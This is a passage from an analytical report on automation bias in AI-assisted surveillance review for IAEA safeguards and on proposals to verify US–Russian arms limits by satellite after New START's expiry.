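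Correct marks from the model helped both novices and experts, though novices gained more. Wrong output made novices more likely to misclassify a photograph than with no help, while experts did no worse than they did unaided. Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues also report in *Assessing Cognitive Impacts of Errors from Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models* that novices relied on the model more than experts did for the hardest photographs.

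False alarms also affected the two tasks differently. In the letter task, they lowered accuracy only when the model was very reliable, but in the cooling tower task they did so at 80% reliability. Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues (2021) explain in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* that anyone can check whether a letter in a box is a T, but cooling towers are harder to identify, so someone who does not know what one looks like may defer to the box.

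The result for experts is encouraging, since inspectors know what a cask looks like. But the study tested only a few people, and their model was wrong on one photograph in five, which gave them good reason to keep checking. The study does not show how experts would behave after six months with software that was almost always right. Gastelum and colleagues also point out that an inspector may be a novice at a new type of plant.

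They conclude that developers should aim for reasonable performance and put their tools into use early instead of pursuing small improvements. This is sound advice for full review with hints, because the participants saw every picture, but it would be bad advice for flagged-only review. If software found half of the events and the inspector recognised 90% of those, the pair would find 45%.

### Wrong cues in airport screening

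Some evidence on people who search images for a living comes from airport security. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested 112 screeners (115 according to the paper's highlights) at one international airport and analysed the results of 99. The screeners had up to 15 seconds to examine each X-ray image of a bag. Of the 534 images in the main test, 12% contained a bomb, 6% a gun and 6% a knife.

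A simulated explosives detector put a red frame around suspected bombs. It marked 48 of the 64 bombs and raised 32 wrong alarms. For one group of screeners, all the wrong alarms were on harmless bags. For a second group, they were all miscues, in which the frame was around a harmless item while a gun or knife was elsewhere in the bag. A third group saw equal numbers of each.

Screeners' miss rate for knives was about eight percentage points higher when the detector gave miscues. The effect was less consistent for guns, which are easier to see, and screeners found at least 90% of the bombs in every group. In the third group, only eight of the 32 knives were in images with a miscue, half as many as in the second group, yet these screeners were no better at finding knives. The miscues may therefore have affected how they searched other bags.

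The screeners accepted far fewer wrong alarms than correct ones, which Huegli and colleagues see as evidence against complacency. Because 32 of the 80 alarms were wrong, the screeners could hardly stop checking. Frames still distracted them from guns and knives, even though they knew this might happen. The researchers expect the effect to be larger at a real checkpoint, where prohibited items are much rarer.

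A close parallel in surveillance review would be a cask detector marking an empty cask by the pool while someone in the same picture carries a smaller container through a side door. The inspector checks the cask, finds that the operator declared the movement, and goes on to the next picture without noticing the container. The software's correct detection could contribute to this miss by drawing the inspector's attention to the cask.

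### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, without enough checking. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines it through incidents with Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and US Army and Navy air defences. The paper concludes that automation bias can lead knowledgeable users to make crucial and even obvious errors, and recommends countering it through training, design and procedures. Expertise therefore does not fully protect against it, despite the good results of Sandia's experts.

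People also err by overruling a machine that is right. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* attributes part of the problem to people's need to contribute. Researchers interviewed by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy found that people consistently failed to weigh the output of classification tools according to its reliability, as Bayes' rule would require.

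Some reliance on the software is rational by that rule. In the earlier illustration, one period in 10,000 contained an undeclared movement, but only about one in 198,000 of the periods without an alarm did. An inspector with limited time would be right to spend less of it on those periods. But the calculation assumes that the software is as likely to detect a deliberate diversion as any other movement. If a state has found a method that the software never recognises, the chance stays at about one in 10,000 even when there is no alarm, and the inspector cannot tell from the screen whether this has happened.

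### The case for human judgement

People who want humans to keep control of safeguards usually appeal to context, accountability, the state's right to an explanation and legal authority. Only context directly concerns whether anyone would detect a diversion.

An inspector who knows that the operator was testing a crane on Tuesday can quickly dismiss an alarm from that day. But much of this knowledge is in declarations and logs, which software can also compare with the pictures. It is harder to replace what inspectors learn at the plant, such as which door the staff actually use or how someone reacted to an awkward question. The case for human review based on such knowledge is therefore strong for inspectors who visit, but considerably weaker for a reviewer who has never been in the building. Such knowledge also doesn't help with events that the reviewer never sees.

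Accountability means a named person can be questioned, retrained or removed after a mistake. This improves the work only if that person could have prevented the mistake. Blaming an inspector for missing a cask that the software filtered out would achieve nothing. The people who chose the software's threshold and accepted its test results had more influence over the outcome, so they should have to sign for those decisions.

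A human reviewer can answer a state's questions, but the state can dispute the evidence whether a person or software first noticed the event. Software can also generate explanations, but these may not help its users find errors. Matzen and colleagues cite studies in which users ignored such explanations or came to trust a model too much.

States made their agreements with the IAEA, so the agency has to take responsibility for each safeguards conclusion. Someone with the authority to do so must approve the conclusion, but this doesn't require a person to look at every picture. The agreements also require the agency to "take full account of technological developments", a phrase the IAEA quotes in support of its work on AI. Legal authority is mainly a reason to have a person sign off on conclusions, which adds less to detection than the other arrangements for human review.

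### The IAEA's position

In the report on its January 2025 workshop, the IAEA wrote that AI "cannot replace IAEA analysts and inspectors nor recommend safeguards conclusions". It also listed human control of findings and conclusions among the special requirements of safeguards. The report is not formal policy, since a disclaimer makes the participants responsible for the views in it, but the agency planned to use it in drafting internal rules on AI.

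The report's statement that AI "does not reason but generates patterns from data" is out of date. Current models solve difficult problems that take long chains of reasoning, so this is no longer a good reason to keep them from drawing conclusions. Better reasons are that the agency has almost no real diversions on which to test a model's judgement, and that states have to be willing to accept the result. The word "cannot" is best read as a rule about who may decide, which the agency could defend however capable the models became.

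Grossi, the agency's director general, made a similar commitment in June 2026. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, quotes him as promising "human-in-the-loop guarantees" and saying that the agency would never do anything "without the critical eye of our experts". These promises rule out a fully automatic system but could describe any of the four arrangements, including the one in which a human only signs off.

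Grossi also said that nobody could expect the IAEA to hire 50 more inspectors each time a new reactor started up. As a rough estimate, 1,400 cameras each taking a picture every ten minutes would produce 201,600 pictures a day, which would take 56 hours to view at one second per picture. Under European rules, airport screeners get a ten-minute break after about 20 minutes of screening. With the same breaks and a 40-hour week, the IAEA would need about 15 full-time reviewers to look at every picture. At five seconds per picture, the average pace in Sandia's experiment without boxes, it would need over 70, roughly a quarter of its core group of inspectors. The agency could probably staff full review for its most sensitive cameras but not for all of them.

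The IAEA also treats AI in power plants as an aid under human control, according to a 2025 agency report described in *L'AIEA envisage d'accroître l'efficacité des centrales avec l'IA*, an article in the French trade publication Techniques de l'Ingénieur. The article contrasts this with the view of Rian Bahran of the US Department of Energy, who thinks AI could reduce the human share in running a plant to 5%. Inspectors at such a plant would have fewer staff to ask about an unexplained event.

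### Keeping the reviewer's judgement independent

Flagged-only review makes poor use of two reviewers, because it finds an event only if the software flags it and the inspector then confirms it. If the inspector instead reviewed the footage without seeing the software's answers, and the agency followed up whatever either of them found, only events that both missed would go undetected. With the miss rates used above, that is 5% × 10%, or 0.5% of events, so the same inspector and software would find 99.5% of events instead of 85.5%.

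This assumes that the software and the inspector make independent errors, which is optimistic, because a crane that hides a cask from one also hides it from the other. Independent review also saves no working time, so an agency might use it on only a random tenth of the footage. That would raise detection only to about 86.9%, but it would let the agency estimate the total number of events, including those that both missed. If the software found 95 events in that tenth, the inspector found 90, and 85 or 86 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 95 × 90 ÷ 85.5, or about 100. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking and releasing some animals and then counting how many of them appear in a second catch. If the software and the inspector tend to miss the same events, the estimate will be too low.

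Research on cancer screening supports hiding the software's answer at first. According to Matzen and colleagues, Kunar and Watson found that warning people about the drawbacks of computer-generated marks on mammograms had little effect, but telling them not to use the marks at all improved their performance on images where the marks were wrong. Hiding the marks would presumably make them easier to ignore. After recording an answer, the inspector could look at the software's alarms and add any events they had missed.

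A less demanding measure is to require two people to agree before dismissing an alarm. If each wrongly dismissed 10% of real events, independently of the other, both would dismiss only 1%, and flagged-only review would find about 94% of events instead of 85.5%. The second opinion would take very little time with a list as short as the 11 events in the European Commission's example. Huegli and colleagues go further, recommending that airports do a secondary search of every bag that sets off the explosives detector, whatever the screener thinks of the image. Safeguards agencies could do something similar for the most important alarms, such as always checking them against the operator's log and the seals.

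Gastelum and colleagues recommend setting the software to produce more false alarms and fewer misses, because people correct false alarms more easily. Matzen and colleagues found some further support for this. With a model that was 90% accurate, participants recognised 89% of its false alarms when these made up two-thirds of its errors, but only 50% when they made up one-third. Participants also found 44% of the targets the model missed in the first case and 26% in the second, though that difference was not statistically significant.

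The approach has a limit, because people begin to ignore alarms when too many are false. Suppose a lower threshold raised the share of events the software finds from 95% to 99%. The gain would disappear if the longer list reduced the share of those events that the inspector recognizes from 90% to about 86%. An agency would have to measure both effects before choosing a threshold.

Airports also insert test events into real work. Their software adds stored X-ray images of weapons to the images of passengers' bags. According to Huegli and colleagues, this and covert tests together raise the share of bags with a prohibited item to about 2–4%. The airport can measure how many of the test items each screener finds. The extra targets should also help keep screeners alert, although targets this rare are still easy to miss.

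An inspectorate could do the same with staged or artificial cask movements. It could add them to the list of alarms to test the inspector alone, but it would have to insert them before the software ran to test the whole process, because only then could the software filter them out. About 60 test pictures in a list of 2,000 would be 3% of what the inspector saw. The inspectorate would have to use copies rather than the signed originals and reveal the test events before anyone wrote to the state about them.

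## Proposals to verify without inspectors on site

The idea of verifying without inspectors returned because inspections had stopped under New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear weapons. The treaty, signed in 2010, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Russia refused inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023. The limits ended when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Woolf (2026), in *Four options for arms control after New START*, points out that both countries also lost the insight and predictability that monitoring had given them.

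Three months before the expiry, *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) proposed an interim agreement that the two sides would verify mainly by satellite. Morić works at Princeton University and Korda at the Federation of American Scientists, a US think tank.

### Counting weapons and accounting for material

The proposal is for arms control, which is a different task from safeguards. Two nuclear-armed rivals count each other's weapons, and most of what they count is large. New START covered missiles, submarine launch tubes and heavy bombers, and capped each side at 800 launchers and bombers. Under safeguards, the IAEA has to account for kilograms of material, much of it indoors, at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations.

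Arms control can also tolerate more error than safeguards can. Ten hidden warheads would add less than 1% to an arsenal of 1,550 and would hardly change the balance between the two countries. In a state without nuclear weapons, one missing significant quantity of nuclear material could become its first bomb. A method that reliably detects only large violations might therefore be good enough for arms control but not for safeguards.

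How much uncertainty to accept in a treaty is a political decision. In talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963, Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical expert, according to War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*. In July 1962, President Kennedy had questioned whether the United States needed to insist on inspection "on all subjects". He asked instead whether US intelligence systems could detect nuclear weapons in space, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025).

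The closest precedent for the new proposal is SALT II, a 1979 US–Soviet treaty. The US Senate never ratified it, but both countries observed it until 1986 and used satellites and other intelligence to check each other's compliance.

In January 2025, the US State Department judged with high confidence that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above New START's limits. Morić and Korda take this as a sign that remote monitoring can detect significant violations for at least two years after the last inspection. Their inference is only partly convincing, because if Russia stayed within the limits, there was no large violation to detect. US analysts could also draw on intercepted communications, human sources and knowledge from years of inspections, none of which satellites provide.

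### How cooperative technical means would work

Arms control treaties use the term "national technical means" for a state's own satellites and other intelligence systems, and forbid other parties from interfering with them. Morić and Korda propose that states also help each other monitor by satellite, an approach they call "cooperative technical means."

The United States and Russia would first recommit to New START's limits and resume exchanging data on the number, type and location of their weapons. They would also notify each other when they built, moved or scrapped a weapon. They would then use satellites to check these declarations, much as an IAEA inspector checks a state's nuclear material accounts.

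New missile silos are the easiest item to check because building them takes heavy equipment and digs up a lot of earth, about 1,100 cubic metres for a US Minuteman silo. Korda (2026) recalls in *Eyes in the Sky* that researchers without access to secret intelligence discovered 320 new silos in China in 2021.

To find out whether a silo holds a missile, the inspecting side would choose the silo and a time, and the host would open the door as a satellite passed. The best ordinary commercial images, in which each pixel covers about 30 centimetres, may not be sharp enough. In one picture of a submarine with its hatches open, Morić and Korda could not tell whether five bumps were protective seals or missiles in their canisters. US government satellites have a resolution of 10 centimetres or better, as outsiders learned in 2019 when President Trump posted a secret picture of a failed Iranian launch.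 A host could still put an inflatable dummy or a cover in the silo. The two sides could make such deception harder by agreeing to light the interior, paint the missiles in distinctive colours or place radar reflectors in empty silos.

Verifying bombers would require the most software. Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and measure the reflections, so they work at night and through cloud. An algorithm would find and classify the aircraft in a radar image of a base, then count the nuclear bombers. On the next clear day, the system would point an optical satellite, which takes sharper images, at the base to read a code painted on each bomber's wings or fuselage. Analysts would compare the codes with the declared list.

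If a base is supposed to have 20 bombers and the radar finds 19, the missing one may be in a hangar or in the air. New START let bombers leave their declared bases temporarily but required a notification if they stayed away for more than 24 hours. A similar rule would let analysts check whether the host had reported the absence.

The codes matter because aircraft can look almost identical from orbit. Nuclear-capable B-52s have a small fin on each side that other B-52s lack, but the fin is only about 30 centimetres long, or a single pixel in a commercial image. But the host paints the codes, so it could put the same one on two bombers, and analysts would discover this only if both were visible at different bases at about the same time.

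Lorry-mounted missile launchers would also carry codes or simpler markings while at base. Under New START, the host had an hour after an inspection was announced before it had to lock down the base, which was often enough time for Russia to drive its launchers out. A satellite check could improve on this because inspectors would not need to travel to the base, although the host would still need some notice to bring the launchers into view.

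### Counting warheads from orbit

A long-range missile can carry several re-entry vehicles, the cones that protect warheads on their way back through the atmosphere. Under New START, inspectors visited a missile of their choice and counted the covered cones on it. If the host said a cone was a non-nuclear decoy, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector. Morić and Korda propose that the host instead remove the missile's nose cover and show the re-entry vehicles to a satellite.

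They concede that a satellite could not tell a warhead from a decoy. This matters less for an agreement that only sets a maximum number of warheads, because a missile displaying three re-entry vehicles has at most three warheads on it, and any decoys passed off as warheads would count towards the host's limit. It matters much more when a state promises to dismantle warheads, since the state could present dummies for destruction and keep the real ones.

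The time before the satellite passes seems to be a more serious gap. New START's inspectors could continuously watch the equipment that moved the front of the missile, so nobody could remove a re-entry vehicle on the way. In a remote check, the host's crew would work unobserved until the agreed moment. Morić and Korda reply that the inspecting side would name the missile too late for the host to alter it. That may be true, but it would need testing with real crews.

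Remote checks would disturb a base less than a visit, so the parties could make more of them. Suppose a country has 400 missiles and has secretly put extra warheads on 20, and that checking any of those 20 would reveal the extra warheads. Ten random checks would have about a 40% chance of catching at least one of the 20, and 50 checks about a 94% chance. If only five missiles carried extra warheads, the chances would be 12% and 49%. The example illustrates why Morić and Korda expect their system to expose large-scale cheating but to miss some small-scale cheating.

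A counting rule would make the display unnecessary. New START counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, whatever it could carry. If a new agreement counted four warheads for every missile of a type that could carry eight, 200 such missiles would count as 800 warheads but could carry 1,600. Counting eight would prevent this undercount but penalise a country that put fewer warheads on each missile.

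Stored warheads are even harder to verify. New START did not limit them, and its inspectors could not enter the storage sites. Morić and Korda suggest monitoring the roads outside. Software can compare two radar images of the same place and detect changes in the ground too slight to see in a photograph, including vehicle tracks. The host country could cover the access road with compacted sand or lay heavy chains across it, so that a passing lorry would leave a trace for the next satellite to detect. Concrete blocks in front of the bunkers would slow any removal of warheads and require a crane.

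These measures would show that something had moved, but not what it was. The plan for storage also begins with people on site confirming that places the host had declared free of nuclear weapons were free of them. Morić and Korda hope that inspections will return once relations improve, partly because inspections would give remote monitoring a better starting point. Their proposal therefore supports managing without inspectors for a while, but only weakly supports abolishing them.

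They are somewhat inconsistent about how well it would work. They write in one passage that satellites could provide the same degree of transparency as New START if all parties cooperated, but in another that the chance of detecting violations would at first be lower. The second claim is more plausible, since nobody has tried most of these measures together.

### Virtual inspections and monitoring from the fence

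Glaser and Niemeyer compared several alternatives to satellites for keeping inspectors out of sensitive buildings, including one that resembles a video call. Their comparison is a chapter in Göttsche and Glaser's *Toward Nuclear Disarmament* (2021), a collection that the German foreign ministry published.

In a virtual inspection, the host's staff carry out the inspection steps while inspectors follow on live video from outside the building or from another country. The host shows only what is relevant, so it does not have to spend weeks hiding everything else before a visit. The inspectors need to know that the video is live, unaltered and from the right place. They could have the staff show objects or patterns on camera that only the inspectors know in advance and that change at short intervals, which would make an old recording useless.

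Such patterns establish the time better than the place. The host could build a copy of the storage hall elsewhere and show the correct pattern there. The inspectors would also depend on the host's staff to point the camera at a side door, and could not open the door themselves. Glaser and Niemeyer suggest that the IAEA could use the method for routine jobs such as checking seals, with inspectors watching from Vienna. This seems one of its most promising uses, because each seal's number and location are already on record.

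In a related proposal for disarming North Korea, the two sides would jointly put weapons or other controlled items into containers and seal them. The host could then hide the containers wherever it liked. Each seal would display a frequently changing code, as the small devices that banks issue for logging in do. If the code had six digits, a host that had broken the seal would have a one-in-a-million chance of guessing the current code. The inspectors could check that 100 containers remained closed without knowing where any of them were.

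This method maintains continuity of knowledge without a camera or a known location. Like the seal on a fuel cask, it preserves what was established when the container was closed. It cannot reveal an additional weapon that was never put in a container, and inspectors must be present at the start for the joint sealing.

Perimeter monitoring, by contrast, keeps inspectors at the gate. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, each side monitored one of the other's missile factories for 13 years, with up to 30 resident inspectors who weighed, measured and X-rayed what came out. Inspections under this treaty cost about half as much as the IAEA's budget at the time, which covered more than 900 facilities. Sensors could now replace some of the inspectors, but Glaser and Niemeyer expect the method to remain complex and fairly expensive.

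They also apply it to uranium enrichment. In two weeks, a large plant might take in about seven cylinders of natural uranium and send out four of low-enriched uranium. Producing one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium in that time would leave about 60% of one product cylinder missing, or 15% of the expected output. The weapon material would be small enough to smuggle out, so the shortfall would be the better clue. But if the plant sent out one cylinder partly full, a camera at the gate would still record four. A person or an instrument has to weigh them, and the warning might come too late.

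Glaser and Niemeyer are more cautious about satellites than Morić and Korda. They doubt that satellites could play the main part in confirming limits on warheads, which are small and can travel in inconspicuous vehicles. They conclude that remote methods could complement inspections and reduce their number, but that inspections will remain important.

### What remote sensing gives away

Keeping inspectors out of a base protects the host, because an inspector inside may learn things unrelated to the treaty. Morić and Korda add that a sensor hundreds of kilometres up cannot measure a re-entry vehicle's dimensions or tell what it is made of. The host also controls what it uncovers and for how long.

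Monitoring from space can reveal where weapons are, which is more dangerous than revealing a warhead's design. Countries put missiles on lorries and submarines so that an enemy cannot destroy them all in a first strike. If a rival could track every launcher, a country might fear losing its ability to retaliate and prepare to fire sooner in a crisis. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) criticises research on verification technology for concentrating on transparency and neglecting these security risks.

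Whether satellites can already do this is uncertain. *AI and ISR*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a view that a moderately sized group of radar satellites could cover most likely deployment areas almost continuously. In 2021, Glaser and Niemeyer thought almost continuous monitoring of even one site was difficult and perhaps impractical. Radar satellites have multiplied since then, but the forum post is a weak basis for concluding that mobile missiles have become easy targets.

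Morić and Korda partly address the problem by letting the host remove or cover the markings when launchers leave on patrol. The rival could then count launchers at the base but could not use the markings to identify them in the forest. A remaining risk is that every cooperative display would give the rival clear, correctly labelled pictures of the launchers, which it could use to train software to find them elsewhere.

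Satellites would watch the host state even if it refused an agreement, so the burden of an agreement should be judged against the monitoring that already happens. The host would also have to display its weapons and promise not to conceal them. This added burden seems small for bombers parked in the open at well-known bases, but for mobile missiles it could be enough reason to refuse. A state might reasonably accept monitoring of its bombers and reject monitoring of its mobile missiles.

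War on the Rocks describes a similar difficulty in proposals to verify limits on AI development. Each measure that gives more assurance may also reveal more secrets, and better analysis increases both the assurance and the risk of exposure. Blurring the images protects the host but leaves more doubt about compliance. A neutral body could analyse the images and release only the totals, but both sides would have to trust it and would probably keep using their own satellites.

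On 26 October 2026 the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, held an online event on *Opportunities & Risks of AI-driven Satellite Computer Vision for Nuclear Weapons Monitoring*. One of its fellows, Al-Sayed, studies how biased training data could affect the interpretation of images of nuclear forces. A biased model could be dangerous even without a treaty, because mistaking fuel lorries for missile launchers might make it look as if a rival was preparing for war.

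### The case for replacement, premise by premise

The case for replacing inspectors with image analysis holds only if images capture what matters, software reads them reliably, cheating is harder than complying, and states accept the result.

Satellite images show launchers much better than they show warheads. Defenders of remote verification can answer that treaties should limit the weapons satellites can see, as they did in the 1970s, and use counting rules for the rest. This would preserve something like New START, but US negotiators have wanted more. The Cipher Brief's *After New START* reports that Rose Gottemoeller, who led the US team for New START, told the Senate in February 2026 that the next agreement with Russia should cover all warheads. That would include the 1,000 to 2,000 shorter-range weapons that Russia is thought to have, mostly in storage. This approach works even less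 well for safeguards, because the IAEA cannot choose to ignore enrichment levels or the contents of a cask.

Software errors are less of an obstacle in arms control than one might expect. A program that classified each of 60 bombers correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 60 right only about 5% of the time. But analysts could check 60 aircraft by eye in an afternoon and look again after the next satellite pass, and the painted codes would make this easier. Software saves labour in counting 800 launchers and bombers, but it is hardly essential.

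Searching a whole country for undeclared sites involves far too many images for people to view. Glaser and Niemeyer doubt that software can learn to recognise secret warhead stores, because there are few known examples and the stores have no obvious unique features. Morić and Korda are more hopeful, pointing to the bunkers, several layers of fencing and covered loading areas that helped analysts identify storage sites in Belarus and the United States. A deliberately hidden store would probably be harder to find than these successes suggest, because its builders could avoid the familiar layout. A state could also try to mislead the software, as it could with a surveillance camera.

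Satellites follow predictable orbits, so a host that wants to cheat can plan around them. Sandia estimated in 2000 that loading a large Russian missile into its silo took about 12 hours. If satellites passed once a day at known times, a crew could do the work between passes. With a pass every four hours, day and night, about three would occur during the loading. The host might then call the work maintenance, but it could not do so for dozens of silos without creating an unusual pattern.

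Between two large nuclear powers, cheating enough to matter therefore looks harder than complying. This reasoning does not apply to safeguards, where one successful removal of spent fuel may be enough for a first weapon.

The fourth premise is the least secure at present. *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (Schneider, 2026) objects that President Putin's offer to observe the old limits for another year came without any verification. *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't* (Albertson, 2026) proposes a new treaty built around inspections and information sharing, with numerical limits secondary. An agreement without inspectors would lack the part that critics like these value most.

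Access to images is also unequal. Few countries can redirect a satellite at short notice or analyse everything it sends back, and a state accused of cheating may not believe pictures from its accuser. Morić and Korda therefore recommend commercial images, which governments can publish without revealing what their own satellites can do. Anyone could then examine the evidence, but Moscow or Beijing might still reject it because most commercial suppliers are in the United States or allied countries.

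The best reply to doubts that states would accept remote verification is that Russia opposes intrusive inspections, so the realistic alternative to satellites may be no verification at all. This is a good argument for trying remote verification between the United States and Russia. It is much weaker where states still welcome inspectors, as they do at most facilities under IAEA safeguards, because replacing inspectors there would give up something states already accept.

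The governments have not yet agreed even to the first step in Morić and Korda's plan. Hours after New START expired, Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". Tandon (2026) reports in *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends* that Trump's spokeswoman, when asked whether the two countries would keep to the old limits in the meantime, replied "Not to my knowledge". The Trump administration wanted China to join any new deal, but China declined.

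On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals, but Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it negotiates. The leaders set no timetable for the dialogue, and according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with the summit's decisions.
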